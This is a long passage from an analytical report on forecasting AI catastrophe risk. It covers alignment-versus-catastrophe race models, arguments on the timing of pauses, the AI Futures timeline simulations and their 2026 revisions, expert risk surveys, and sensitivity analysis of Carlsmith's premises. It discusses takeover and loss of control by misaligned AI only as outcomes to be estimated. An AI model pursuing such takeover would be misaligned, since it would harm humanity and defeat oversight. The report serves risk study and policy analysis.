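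These totals depend heavily on the assumption that the race must end in either alignment or catastrophe. If alignment is never solved, the formula makes a catastrophe certain eventually, whereas in Bates's model an AI can also fail to clear a hurdle. The effect of delay is more informative. Each extra year before AGI multiplies the risk by e^(−*a*), whatever the value of *h*, so if *a* is 2% a year, the risk halves every 35 years. Bates's halving between 2024 and 2070 corresponds to a rate of about 1.5%.

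Other forecasts imply different rates. If 2028 and 2065 represent Lifland's periods of 2025–2030 and after 2060, a rate of about 0.8% a year in the formula reproduces the fall in his conditional risk from 60% to 45%. The pooled Metaculus figures fall more steeply, from 50% to 15%, which implies a rate of about 3.3% a year. These conversions are rough because they attribute the whole fall to extra research time.

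A forecaster who is unsure when AGI will arrive should average the risks for each possible arrival time, rather than calculate the risk for the average time. If arrival in 5 years and in 44 years are equally likely, the risk is the average of 30% and 14%, or about 22%. Using the average time, 24.5 years, gives only about 20%, because the risk falls fastest in the early years. The difference is small here, but it grows with the rate of safety progress.

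The next table keeps *h* at 1% a year and changes the assumption about alignment.

| Assumption about alignment | Risk if AGI arrives in 5 years | Risk if AGI arrives in 44 years |
|---|---|---|
| A complete solution arrives at 2% a year | 30% | 14% |
| A complete solution arrives in exactly 50 years | 36% | 6% |
| The danger shrinks steadily by 2% a year | 36% | 19% |
| A complete solution arrives at 2% a year before AGI and 10% a year after it | 8% | 4% |

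A 2% chance of solving alignment each year gives an average wait of 50 years, so the first two rows differ only in whether the date of the solution is uncertain. This uncertainty lowers the risk when AGI comes early and raises it when AGI comes late, as with the ten forecasters.

### One solution or many precautions?

Bates treated alignment as a single event that removes the danger completely. He later thought he might have been "over-zealous", since people might accept a solution that lowered the risk to, say, that of nuclear war. In the third row of the table, the danger instead shrinks a little every year. The average danger at each date is the same as in the first row, but the overall risk of catastrophe is higher. This is because the first row concentrates the danger in worlds where no solution arrives, and each of those worlds can have only one catastrophe.

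Safety in other fields has usually come from adding precautions and fixing their faults. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts the same for AI, with a guess that 10–20% of the work is done. Someone who thinks alignment needs a conceptual breakthrough would find Bates's single event more natural. According to the essay, such a breakthrough may be needed, but it is doubtful that only one special discovery will help.

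Treating alignment as solved at a single point in time also requires agreement about what counts as solved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes a researcher who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article itself argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. If experts can disagree about whether alignment is nearly solved, two people who give the same date may have very different achievements in mind.

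In an exploratory version of his model, Bates used a softer definition under which alignment also counts as solved if researchers develop a test that shows whether an AI is safe before anyone exposes it to high-risk situations, since governments might then ban unsafe AIs. This shifted considerably more probability from catastrophe to alignment. He guessed that a plausible model of alignment in several steps might halve the risk again, but he left the result out of his main findings because he wasn't confident that he understood the technical details.

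### Does safety progress come from time?

In both Bates's model and the formula, alignment gets closer as years pass, but progress may depend more on how many people work on it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* therefore measures effort in person-years, and estimates the total so far at 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle value of 10,000. For comparison, it estimates 15,000–30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for the rocketry that led to the Moon landings. Language models produced most of these estimates, and the ranges they gave for AI safety didn't always overlap.

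Suppose that 10,000 person-years of research completed 15% of the work needed to solve alignment. About 57,000 person-years would remain, which would take 3,000 researchers nineteen years and 6,000 researchers half as long. Doubling the workforce would help as much as a delay of nine or ten years. A model based on calendar dates can't represent the choice between them unless the modeller changes the alignment rate by hand.

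Progress in safety research may also depend on having the right AI to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides this research into stages. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its precursors, and they make moderate progress. Once they have the actual system, they can probe it and perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year. He expects it to return to roughly its pre-AGI pace for several years after that, and then to become very slow.

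In the last row of the table, the alignment rate rises from 2% to 10% when AGI arrives, which cuts the risk for an arrival in 5 years from 30% to 8%. That reduces the risk more than waiting until year 44 at the slower rate. But AI may also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. One forecaster scored ten research areas by how easily AI could automate them, and expected most capabilities research to speed up tenfold before most safety research. In the formula, that would raise *h* as well as *a*, and perhaps raise *h* by more.

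### Where Carlsmith's model is better

Bates listed several ways in which his model is worse than Carlsmith's. It is much more complicated. Money or expertise might limit alignment research more than time does. Alignment might also take several steps, which are easy to add to Carlsmith's chain but awkward to fit into the race. Governments might respond to AI risk by changing the funding for safety research. Neither model handles such a response well, but Carlsmith's makes no specific prediction about it, whereas Bates feared that his own could be "simple, compelling and wrong".

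He had represented a process that unfolds over time as a decision tree, which modelling textbooks advise against, and found the result inelegant. He recommended that others rebuild the model with software made for such processes.

The inputs are also limited, because all the dates came from that one small survey, and Bates admitted that some of its questions were ambiguous. When respondents gave no date for alignment, he assumed they thought it was impossible. If they just didn't know, his model underestimates the chance that alignment will be solved.

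Bates also assumed that AGI was certain to arrive before 2070, to match the contest's question, so the 6.7% is the risk given AGI by that date and leaves out worlds where researchers have longer. He noted that whether alignment comes before a catastrophe matters much less to people who expect a catastrophe soon, since alignment then has little time to be solved. For someone with the short timelines of Lifland's group in 2026, Bates's one-third reduction in risk is probably too large, unless safety research has also sped up.

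### How long is it worth waiting?

Several models make the length of a delay an input, so that users can look for the best delay. An early example, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the background risk of other catastrophes while humanity waits. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background risk. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional increase of about 0.6%. Waiting is worthwhile if the background risk is 0.2% a year, but not if it is 1%.

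*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives a similar rule for total existential risk. Delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other risks. Superintelligence could remove most of those other risks, so a delay prolongs exposure to them. McAleese's main examples of risks that could grow during the delay are engineered pathogens and advanced nanotechnology.

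Including other catastrophes, Bates's third runner, in the formula can change the conclusion. Suppose *a* is still 2%, *h* is still 1%, and other catastrophes remain possible until a safe AGI exists. If their chance of occurring is 0.2% a year, delaying AGI from year 5 to year 44 lowers the total risk from 35% to 23%. If it is 1% a year, the same delay raises the total from 48% to 49%. The risk from AI still falls by more than two-thirds in the second case, so a model that reported only AI risk would make the delay look very beneficial.

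Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and tries to maximise their years of life, which greatly strengthens the case against waiting. He assumes an average remaining life of 40 years, so about one person in forty dies in each year of delay, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. In his models, the best delay is usually zero or a few years. It is longest at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting barely reduces the risk.

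Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because of how he divides safety research into stages. One reader of the forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it as a vague argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he didn't endorse the paper's standpoint as a complete view and had isolated one part of a complicated question. His best launch date doesn't minimise the risk of extinction, and the same model would give longer delays if it had a different goal.

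### Pauses in the 2026 models

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models safety knowledge as accumulating throughout a takeoff rather than arriving as a single solution. The takeoff runs from AI that can automate all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Each month of research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. The monthly hazards over the takeoff add up to *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

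At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. A 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues as usual, lowers the risk to 40%. If the computing power freed by the pause also goes to safety research, the risk falls to 15%.

The step from 75% to 40% is the difference between two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, and isn't a finding. The 40% was its estimate for a system of regulation in which outside assessors judge each company's risk. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a limit of 1% existential risk per month as an example. Gan assigned the 40% to a 12-month pause and chose the 8.3% to fit. He calls this a modelling assumption, as does *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which uses the same targets. The 15% also depends on the 75% and 40%, and on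 a further assumption about how much more researchers learn with extra computing power.

Gan uses the model to ask whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. No policy can do both if the productivity of safety research is less than 57% of the fitted value. Gan stresses that nobody has measured this productivity.

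He also differs from Bostrom on when to pause, concluding that the best time is at the beginning. During a pause, the existing AI remains in use and could still cause a catastrophe. In his main scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, and by month 16 an extra month of ordinary safety research does more harm than good. Bostrom's main models leave out the danger from an AGI that exists but hasn't been launched, which makes a late pause look better.

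Gan tested whether more productive research on stronger models would reverse his result. Tripling the productivity by the end of the takeoff didn't change the best starting date for a pause. When he also assumed that half of the early knowledge would become useless for later models, the best start moved to month 9, but the risk was only slightly lower, at 27% compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends on how dangerous an advanced AI is while researchers study it, and on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply.

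A pause can also fail because somebody else continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares pauses that all sides observe with a pause by the leader alone. If takeoff at full speed takes 18 months, a mutual pause of 24 months leaves a catastrophe risk of 6.7%, and one of 36 months leaves 2.3%. If takeoff takes 36 months, the same pauses leave 26.1% and 10.3%. A leader can pause alone for only about a year before the follower overtakes. Even with the best starting date, the risk is then 29% for the 18-month takeoff and 49% for the 36-month takeoff.

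Some proposals involve much longer delays. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but hope to slow it down until the world is ready. With the illustrative rates of 2% and 1%, and counting from 2026, the formula gives a risk of 31% if superintelligence arrives in 2030 and 25% if it arrives in 2040. If extra funding raised the alignment rate to 10% during the ten-year delay, the second figure would fall to 11%.

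In the formula, ten years of waiting removes 6 percentage points of risk, while in Gan's model one year removes 35. The main reason for the difference is the assumed speed of safety progress. Gan assumes 8.3% a month, so a year of research removes 64% of the later danger, compared with 2% in the formula. Forecasters who disagree about the value of a pause could start by comparing how fast they expect safety research to progress.

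## Where do the timeline and conditional-risk inputs come from?

Modellers can now take timelines from detailed simulations of AI progress, which draw on some real measurements, but they still get conditional risk almost entirely by asking people for estimates. The people who forecast timelines and the people who estimate risk often have different capabilities in mind, so their numbers aren't necessarily compatible.

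### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates, in three stages, how AI takes over AI research and how much that speeds the research up.

In the first stage, AI learns to do all the coding. The stage ends with an *automated coder*, which could replace all the programmers at a company trying to build AGI. To estimate when one will arrive, the modellers start from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. They extend the trend and guess what horizon an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, initially guessed a horizon of three years at 80% reliability.

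A plain extrapolation leaves out several factors. Companies can't keep increasing their spending on chips and staff at the present rate forever, which would slow the trend. AI already seems to help researchers somewhat, which would speed it up. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the modellers think the curve must at some point rise faster than an exponential. They call this superexponential growth, and users who disagree can switch it off.

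In the second stage, AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which would make all the company's human researchers obsolete. Its length depends on how good AI's taste already is when the automated coder arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much the extra coding helps. Even unlimited coding would be of little use if the company lacked the computing power to run the experiments.

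The third stage is rapid self-improvement. One milestone here is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence lies well beyond it. Takeoff speed depends mainly on whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less time than the one before. Better taste shortens the doublings, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lengthens them. If each doubling takes *b* times as long as the previous one, the time for *n* doublings is:

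**Time = first doubling × (1 − *b*ⁿ) / (1 − *b*)**

If the first doubling takes a year and *b* is 0.7, ten doublings take 3.2 years, and even infinitely many would take only 3.3. If *b* is 1.2, ten doublings take 26 years. The project's previous model assumed a *b* of roughly 0.7, while the new model's median is 1.2. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of the new model's runs, and in 17% of runs they shorten at least as fast as in the old model. The formula covers only improvements in taste. The full model adds growth in computing power and further gains in coding, so its takeoffs are faster than these figures suggest.

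Each Monte Carlo run follows one path through the three stages. Some of the parameters are based on data, and the AI Futures Project describes the others as "intuitive guesses". Its forecasters therefore run the model with their own parameters and then adjust the result for whatever they think the model omits.

Eli Lifland's runs in December 2025 gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the automated coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about and because companies might run short of training data. He had also pushed back the previous model's dates, and was glad he had. His final distribution gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. He made takeoff faster, raising the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from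 43% to 60%.

### The earlier model and its critics

The project had published a simpler timelines model in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid AI progress. That model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. With parameters set to their medians, one version forecast its arrival in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially.

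A long critique posted online in 2025 criticized each part of the model, and its superexponential curve became a central point of dispute. Suppose, for example, that the next doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 50 months. This calculation does not use the present horizon, so an AI that can manage ten-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that can manage ten-hour tasks. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, even though it looks like an extrapolation of measurements.

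One reader plotted the curve separately and complained that the other parameters mostly hid what was happening. He thought an assumption that largely fixed the median deserved more than a mention in a table. The modellers replied that they had not meant to hide it, but agreed that they should perhaps have shown it more prominently. Lifland later listed corrections to the model among his reasons for putting his AGI median at 2033 in July 2025.

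The new model keeps the assumption but treats it as uncertain, and it still matters a great deal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the parameter for superexponential growth can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's researcher thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to settle that parameter. His own model does without it, but he uses the model only for timelines, not takeoff, because it doesn't separate coding from research taste.

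When the AI Futures Project ran the new model with median parameters, the superhuman coder arrived in December 2031, between three and five years later than in the old one. It broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows:

- **Two years** came from a smaller boost to research before full automation. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, so it assumed that doubling the research effort would double the pace of progress indefinitely. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI helps along the way.
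- **One year** came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff.
- **One year** came from counting the computing power that experiments need.
- **One year** came from new parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons.

Most of the delay came from changes to the modelling, which the project says affected its forecasts more than new evidence did. The bug would also have affected any risk model that used the April 2025 dates.

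### The 2026 revisions

The forecasts reversed direction in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its median dates for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. METR had released revised measurements, and newly tested models continued the fast rate of improvement seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

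In August the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon. One was the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it preferred, was *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

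**Months to automated coder = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21**

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, as something like a lower bound, and starting there instead of at 2 pushes the date back by only about two years. His five-month doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the exaggeration is constant, it has little effect on the estimated growth rate, but if it grew as the tools became more popular, the real doubling time is longer.

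The three methods gave similar dates, which the project team found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is fairly weak support for the dates, since the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The biggest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

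Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then kept only the simulated runs in which the speed-up had reached that level by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, to match the smaller effect earlier in the year, the median moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

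A simple way to update a simulation on new evidence is to keep only the runs that match it, but this works poorly when the evidence was unlikely under the model. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4%, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would remain, all with unusual combinations of parameters. If the model's structure is wrong, these runs may match the evidence for the wrong reasons and predict later events poorly. The forecasters looked for reasons the model had been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

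| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the METR report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December figure for Lifland comes from the project's April post and is slightly earlier than the mid-2032 date he first gave. The table understates the overall shift because the milestone in the last two rows is harder to reach than the one in the first two.

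### How far to trust the new dates

These forecasters publish their reasoning and their revisions, which makes their work unusually easy to check. But a modeller who used Lifland's median in a risk model at the start of 2026 would have had to revise it by years before 2026 ended, and may have to revise it again.

Several people who follow the subject closely think the November revision went too far. thezvi considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. Naam relies on OpenAI data in which the length of research tasks that AI completes at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The data come from real work, which time-horizon tests only approximate, but they cover only a few months at one company.

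*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a different objection. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but those findings concern the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines dispute the next step, from an AI that is superb at AI research to one that is superb at everything. That step might require data from medicine, law or manufacturing that no amount of research can produce. The AI Futures Model treats this step as another milestone on the same path and, by its own account, calculates general capabilities only very roughly. The objection is especially important for risk models because most arguments for catastrophe need an AI that can do much more than improve other AIs.

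The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts expects much later dates. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, and superforecasters said 2047. The survey's definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel also answered before METR's report came out. Neither the definition nor the timing seems enough to explain a gap of two decades.

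A modeller can combine conflicting timeline forecasts by weighting them. Giving half the weight to a forecast centred on 2028 and half to one centred on 2050 produces a distribution with two peaks, which a simulation can draw from. Averaging the two medians to get 2039 would be worse, because the years around 2039 might be relatively unlikely under both forecasts.

### Asking safety leaders about risk

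Conditional risk has no equivalent of the time horizon. The most recent substantial set of estimates comes from a survey in February 2026, before a summit for people who lead organisations or research on existential risk and AI safety. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers.

The survey's respondents gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had deployed it. This includes physical jobs, and several respondents said they would otherwise have given earlier dates.

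The 25% comes from a question about extinction by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The question didn't assume that AGI arrives, so the 25% isn't a conditional risk, though the difference may be small for many of the respondents, since they expect AGI well before 2100. A more serious problem is that they disagreed about what counted as the event, so two identical answers could describe quite different futures. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which in that person's view might not make the future bad. Another would not count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence after people had reflected on them.

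The survey also found that people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation. People with shorter and longer timelines differed more about priorities. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while the others leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

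This correlation doesn't show how a person's risk estimate changes with the arrival date, which is the slope a risk model needs. Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2029 and puts the risk at 50% whenever it arrives, while Ben expects it in 2040 and puts the risk at 20% whenever it arrives. The earlier timeline goes with the higher risk, but neither of them believes a later arrival would be safer. Finding the slope requires asking each person to estimate the risk if AGI arrives in each of several periods, as Lifland did for himself in 2022.

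Selection also affects the survey's 25%, which is best read as a summary of what one concerned community believes. People who consider AI harmless rarely lead AI safety organisations, and people who don't expect AGI until 2080 have less reason to. One commenter guessed that the circle of people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Wider recruitment can bring in very different estimates. In a forecasting tournament that also included superforecasters, the 5th percentile for the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, even without the few people who answered zero.

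### Estimating risk from capability tests

There is a more systematic approach in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They wanted to connect an AI's scores on capability tests to the harm it could do. Their method, which they developed on cyber attacks, breaks the expected harm into parts:

**Yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

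In a made-up example, ten criminal groups each make five attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $4 million of damage, so the expected harm is $4 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 6%, the expected harm rises to $24 million a year.

The work has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios. With the categories for attackers, targets and methods that Murray and colleagues used, there are 560 combinations, so they picked the most plausible and informative ones.
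2. Divide each scenario into the parts of the formula, and divide the chance of success into the stages of an attack.
3. Estimate every part as it would be without AI, using past incidents where possible.
4. For each part, pick the test that best matches the skills it requires.
5. Ask experts how AI would change each part at different levels of performance on that test.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

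In the fifth step, an expert looks at a task from the test, supposes that it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, and estimates how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to this AI could write a certain kind of malware. The expert does this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. Experts first answer alone, then discuss their estimates and revise them. Joining up the points produces a curve from test score to probability, so a modeller can read a new model's effect off the curve without interviewing the experts again. The team also tried using language models as additional experts.

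To check that experts were paying attention, the team gave one cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities to assess, including three they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test is a good idea, but it involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past incidents to compare against.

Murray and colleagues' method depends on asking many narrow questions, and they acknowledge the drawbacks. Narrow questions are easier to understand and to match with a test, and the answers show which stage of an attack limits the harm. But experts asked about each hacking method separately will miss some, whereas experts asked whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about such hackers, including methods they could not list. Experts may also picture different methods while answering the narrow questions, in which case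 the combined estimate describes an attack that none of them had in mind. Bates had much the same problem when he mixed answers from different respondents.

As a compromise, the team keeps dividing until an expert can reasonably estimate each part. It stops early where there is data on how often a whole stage succeeds but little on how it succeeds, and it avoids stages whose outcome would change the rest of the route. This seems sensible, but finding out which approach is more accurate would require comparing both kinds of estimate with actual outcomes.

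The method is meant to cover loss of control, among other risks, but it has been tested extensively only on cyber misuse. Applying it to an AI takeover would be hard because the AI is itself the attacker, so the third step has no equivalent, and because there is no record of past takeovers from which to estimate a frequency. The team also does not claim that the method suits diffuse risks that build up over time, which might exclude the gradual loss of control that the MTAIR map included.

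Even so, unlike most risk estimates, the curves relate risk to what an AI can do rather than to a year or a label like "AGI". A timeline model estimates capability at each date. If both used the same measure of capability, a modeller could take the capability for each year from the timeline model and find the corresponding risk on the curves. At present they don't, because the AI Futures Model measures progress with a general index and the cyber curves use specific tests. Those tests were chosen partly because the best AI models still did badly on them, so they will need replacing as AI models improve.

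### Matching the capabilities

Until such a common measure exists, anyone who combines a timeline with a risk estimate has to check that both refer to the same kind of AI. Differences in wording can shift the forecast date by decades. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. The next table compares some of the definitions in use.

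| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Median date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace a company's programmers | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 | November 2026 |
| AGI (survey of safety leaders) | Do over 90% of 2025 jobs, including physical ones | 2033 | February 2026 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outdo 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050 | Spring 2026 |

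Carlsmith's APS system differs from all of these milestones because it has to plan and to understand what it could gain by holding power. An automated coder might write excellent software while understanding little about politics or deception, and an APS system wouldn't need to be able to cut hair or lay bricks. His 7.9% risk is conditional on APS systems being feasible by 2070, so a modeller who wants to combine it with a milestone's date from the table first needs to estimate how long before or after that milestone APS systems will appear.

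Attaching a conditional risk to the wrong milestone can more than triple the estimated risk for a given date. Suppose an automated coder arrives at the start of 2030, and superintelligence carries a 20% risk of immediate catastrophe. A model that attaches the 20% to the automated coder will give a 20% risk from the start of 2030. But under Lifland's takeoff figures from December 2025, superintelligence has only a 30% chance of arriving within one year of an automated coder and a 60% chance within three. The risk is therefore 6% by the start of 2031 and 12% by the start of 2033.

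The two inputs should also assume the same policies. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Before then, some of its members explicitly assumed this, while others had not thought much about it. A modeller who wants the actual probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out that year, the modeller should enter 42%. The conditional risk may also need separate values with and without a slowdown, because building such a system is probably safer in a world that has slowed down on purpose.

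### Drawing arrival and takeoff together

Takeoff speed affects the risk and may be linked to the arrival date. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late, takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the risk of catastrophe is 40% with a fast takeoff and 15% with a slow one. The total risk is 27.5%. If speed and date are independent, early and late arrivals each contribute 13.75 percentage points.

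If 70% of early arrivals have a fast takeoff but only 30% of late ones do, the risk is 32.5% given an early arrival (70% × 40% + 30% × 15%) and 22.5% given a late one.

| | From early arrivals | From late arrivals | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed independent of date | 13.75 points | 13.75 points | 27.5% |
| Early arrivals more often fast | 16.25 points | 11.25 points | 27.5% |
| Late arrivals more often fast | 11.25 points | 16.25 points | 27.5% |

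Total risk stays the same because takeoff is still fast half the time and its danger doesn't depend on the date. A modeller interested only in the total could ignore the link, but in a curve of risk by date, the link raises or lowers the early part by 2.5 points, nearly a fifth.

The total also changes if a fast takeoff is more dangerous when it comes early, perhaps because nobody has prepared for it. Suppose the risk is 60% for an early fast takeoff, 20% for a late fast one, and 15% for a slow one at either time. With independent draws, the total is again 27.5%. If 70% of early arrivals and 30% of late ones are fast, it rises to 31.5%.

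In the AI Futures Model, early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together. In 17% of all runs, taste-driven doublings shorten at least as fast as in the old model. The share is about 35% among runs where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Part of this link comes from parameters that affect progress both before and after full automation. The modellers also built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure that the overall link is correct. He suggested that if AGI takes decades, companies will have accumulated enormous amounts of computing power by then, and the first AGI may improve extremely fast. This scenario corresponds to the last row of the table.

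The safest way to preserve any link between arrival date and takeoff speed in a timeline model is to keep each run whole. For each run, the modeller takes the date and speed together, looks up the risk for that combination, and draws a delay and an outcome as before. Drawing the date from one published chart and the speed from another would break the link, as would moving all the arrival dates by hand after the simulation. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, disagreed with the model's dates for the automated coder, so he gave some runs more weight and others less until the dates matched his own view. This kept the date and takeoff in each run together.

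No published model seems to feed a current timeline simulator into an estimate of catastrophe in this way. The AI Futures Model stops at superintelligence. Gan's pause model comes closest among models that estimate catastrophe, but it begins at the start of the takeoff, so it doesn't produce calendar dates. Connecting the two would take little programming. The missing input is a conditional risk for each combination of arrival date and takeoff speed, and the February survey didn't include a question about it.

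## Which inputs change the result most?

In models that multiply probabilities, such as Carlsmith's, the inputs for alignment difficulty and disempowerment usually change the result most. Timelines tend to matter less, unless the deadline is close or safety research needs time to make progress. Few modellers have published tests of this, so much of the evidence comes from recalculating their figures. Any ranking depends on how widely the analyst varies each input.

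### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method sets one input at a time to a low value and then a high value, keeps the others at their central values, and records how much the result changes. Analysts often plot these changes as a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the widest bar at the top.

When a model multiplies the probabilities of its premises, we can calculate the most that increasing one of them could raise the result without running a simulation. Raising a probability *p* to 100% while leaving the others unchanged multiplies the result by 1/*p*. Raising Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty to 100% would multiply his result by 2.5, while doing the same to his 95% for the last premise would multiply it by only about 1.05.

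This test measures only how far each figure could rise. If any of the six inputs is zero, the product is zero. Halving any one of them halves the result, and other proportional changes also have the same effect whichever input they apply to. To rank the inputs, the analyst has to decide how far each could plausibly move.

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own numbers, which provide one set of ranges. Nine reviewers answered all six questions. The table excludes the highest and lowest answers to each question and shows the result of putting each end of the remaining range into Carlsmith's calculation, which otherwise gives 5.1%.

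| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Risk if the premise were certain | Range of reviewers' answers | Risk across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% (× 1.5) | 30–77% | 2.4–6.1% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% (× 1.25) | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% (× 2.5) | 15–75% | 1.9–9.6% |
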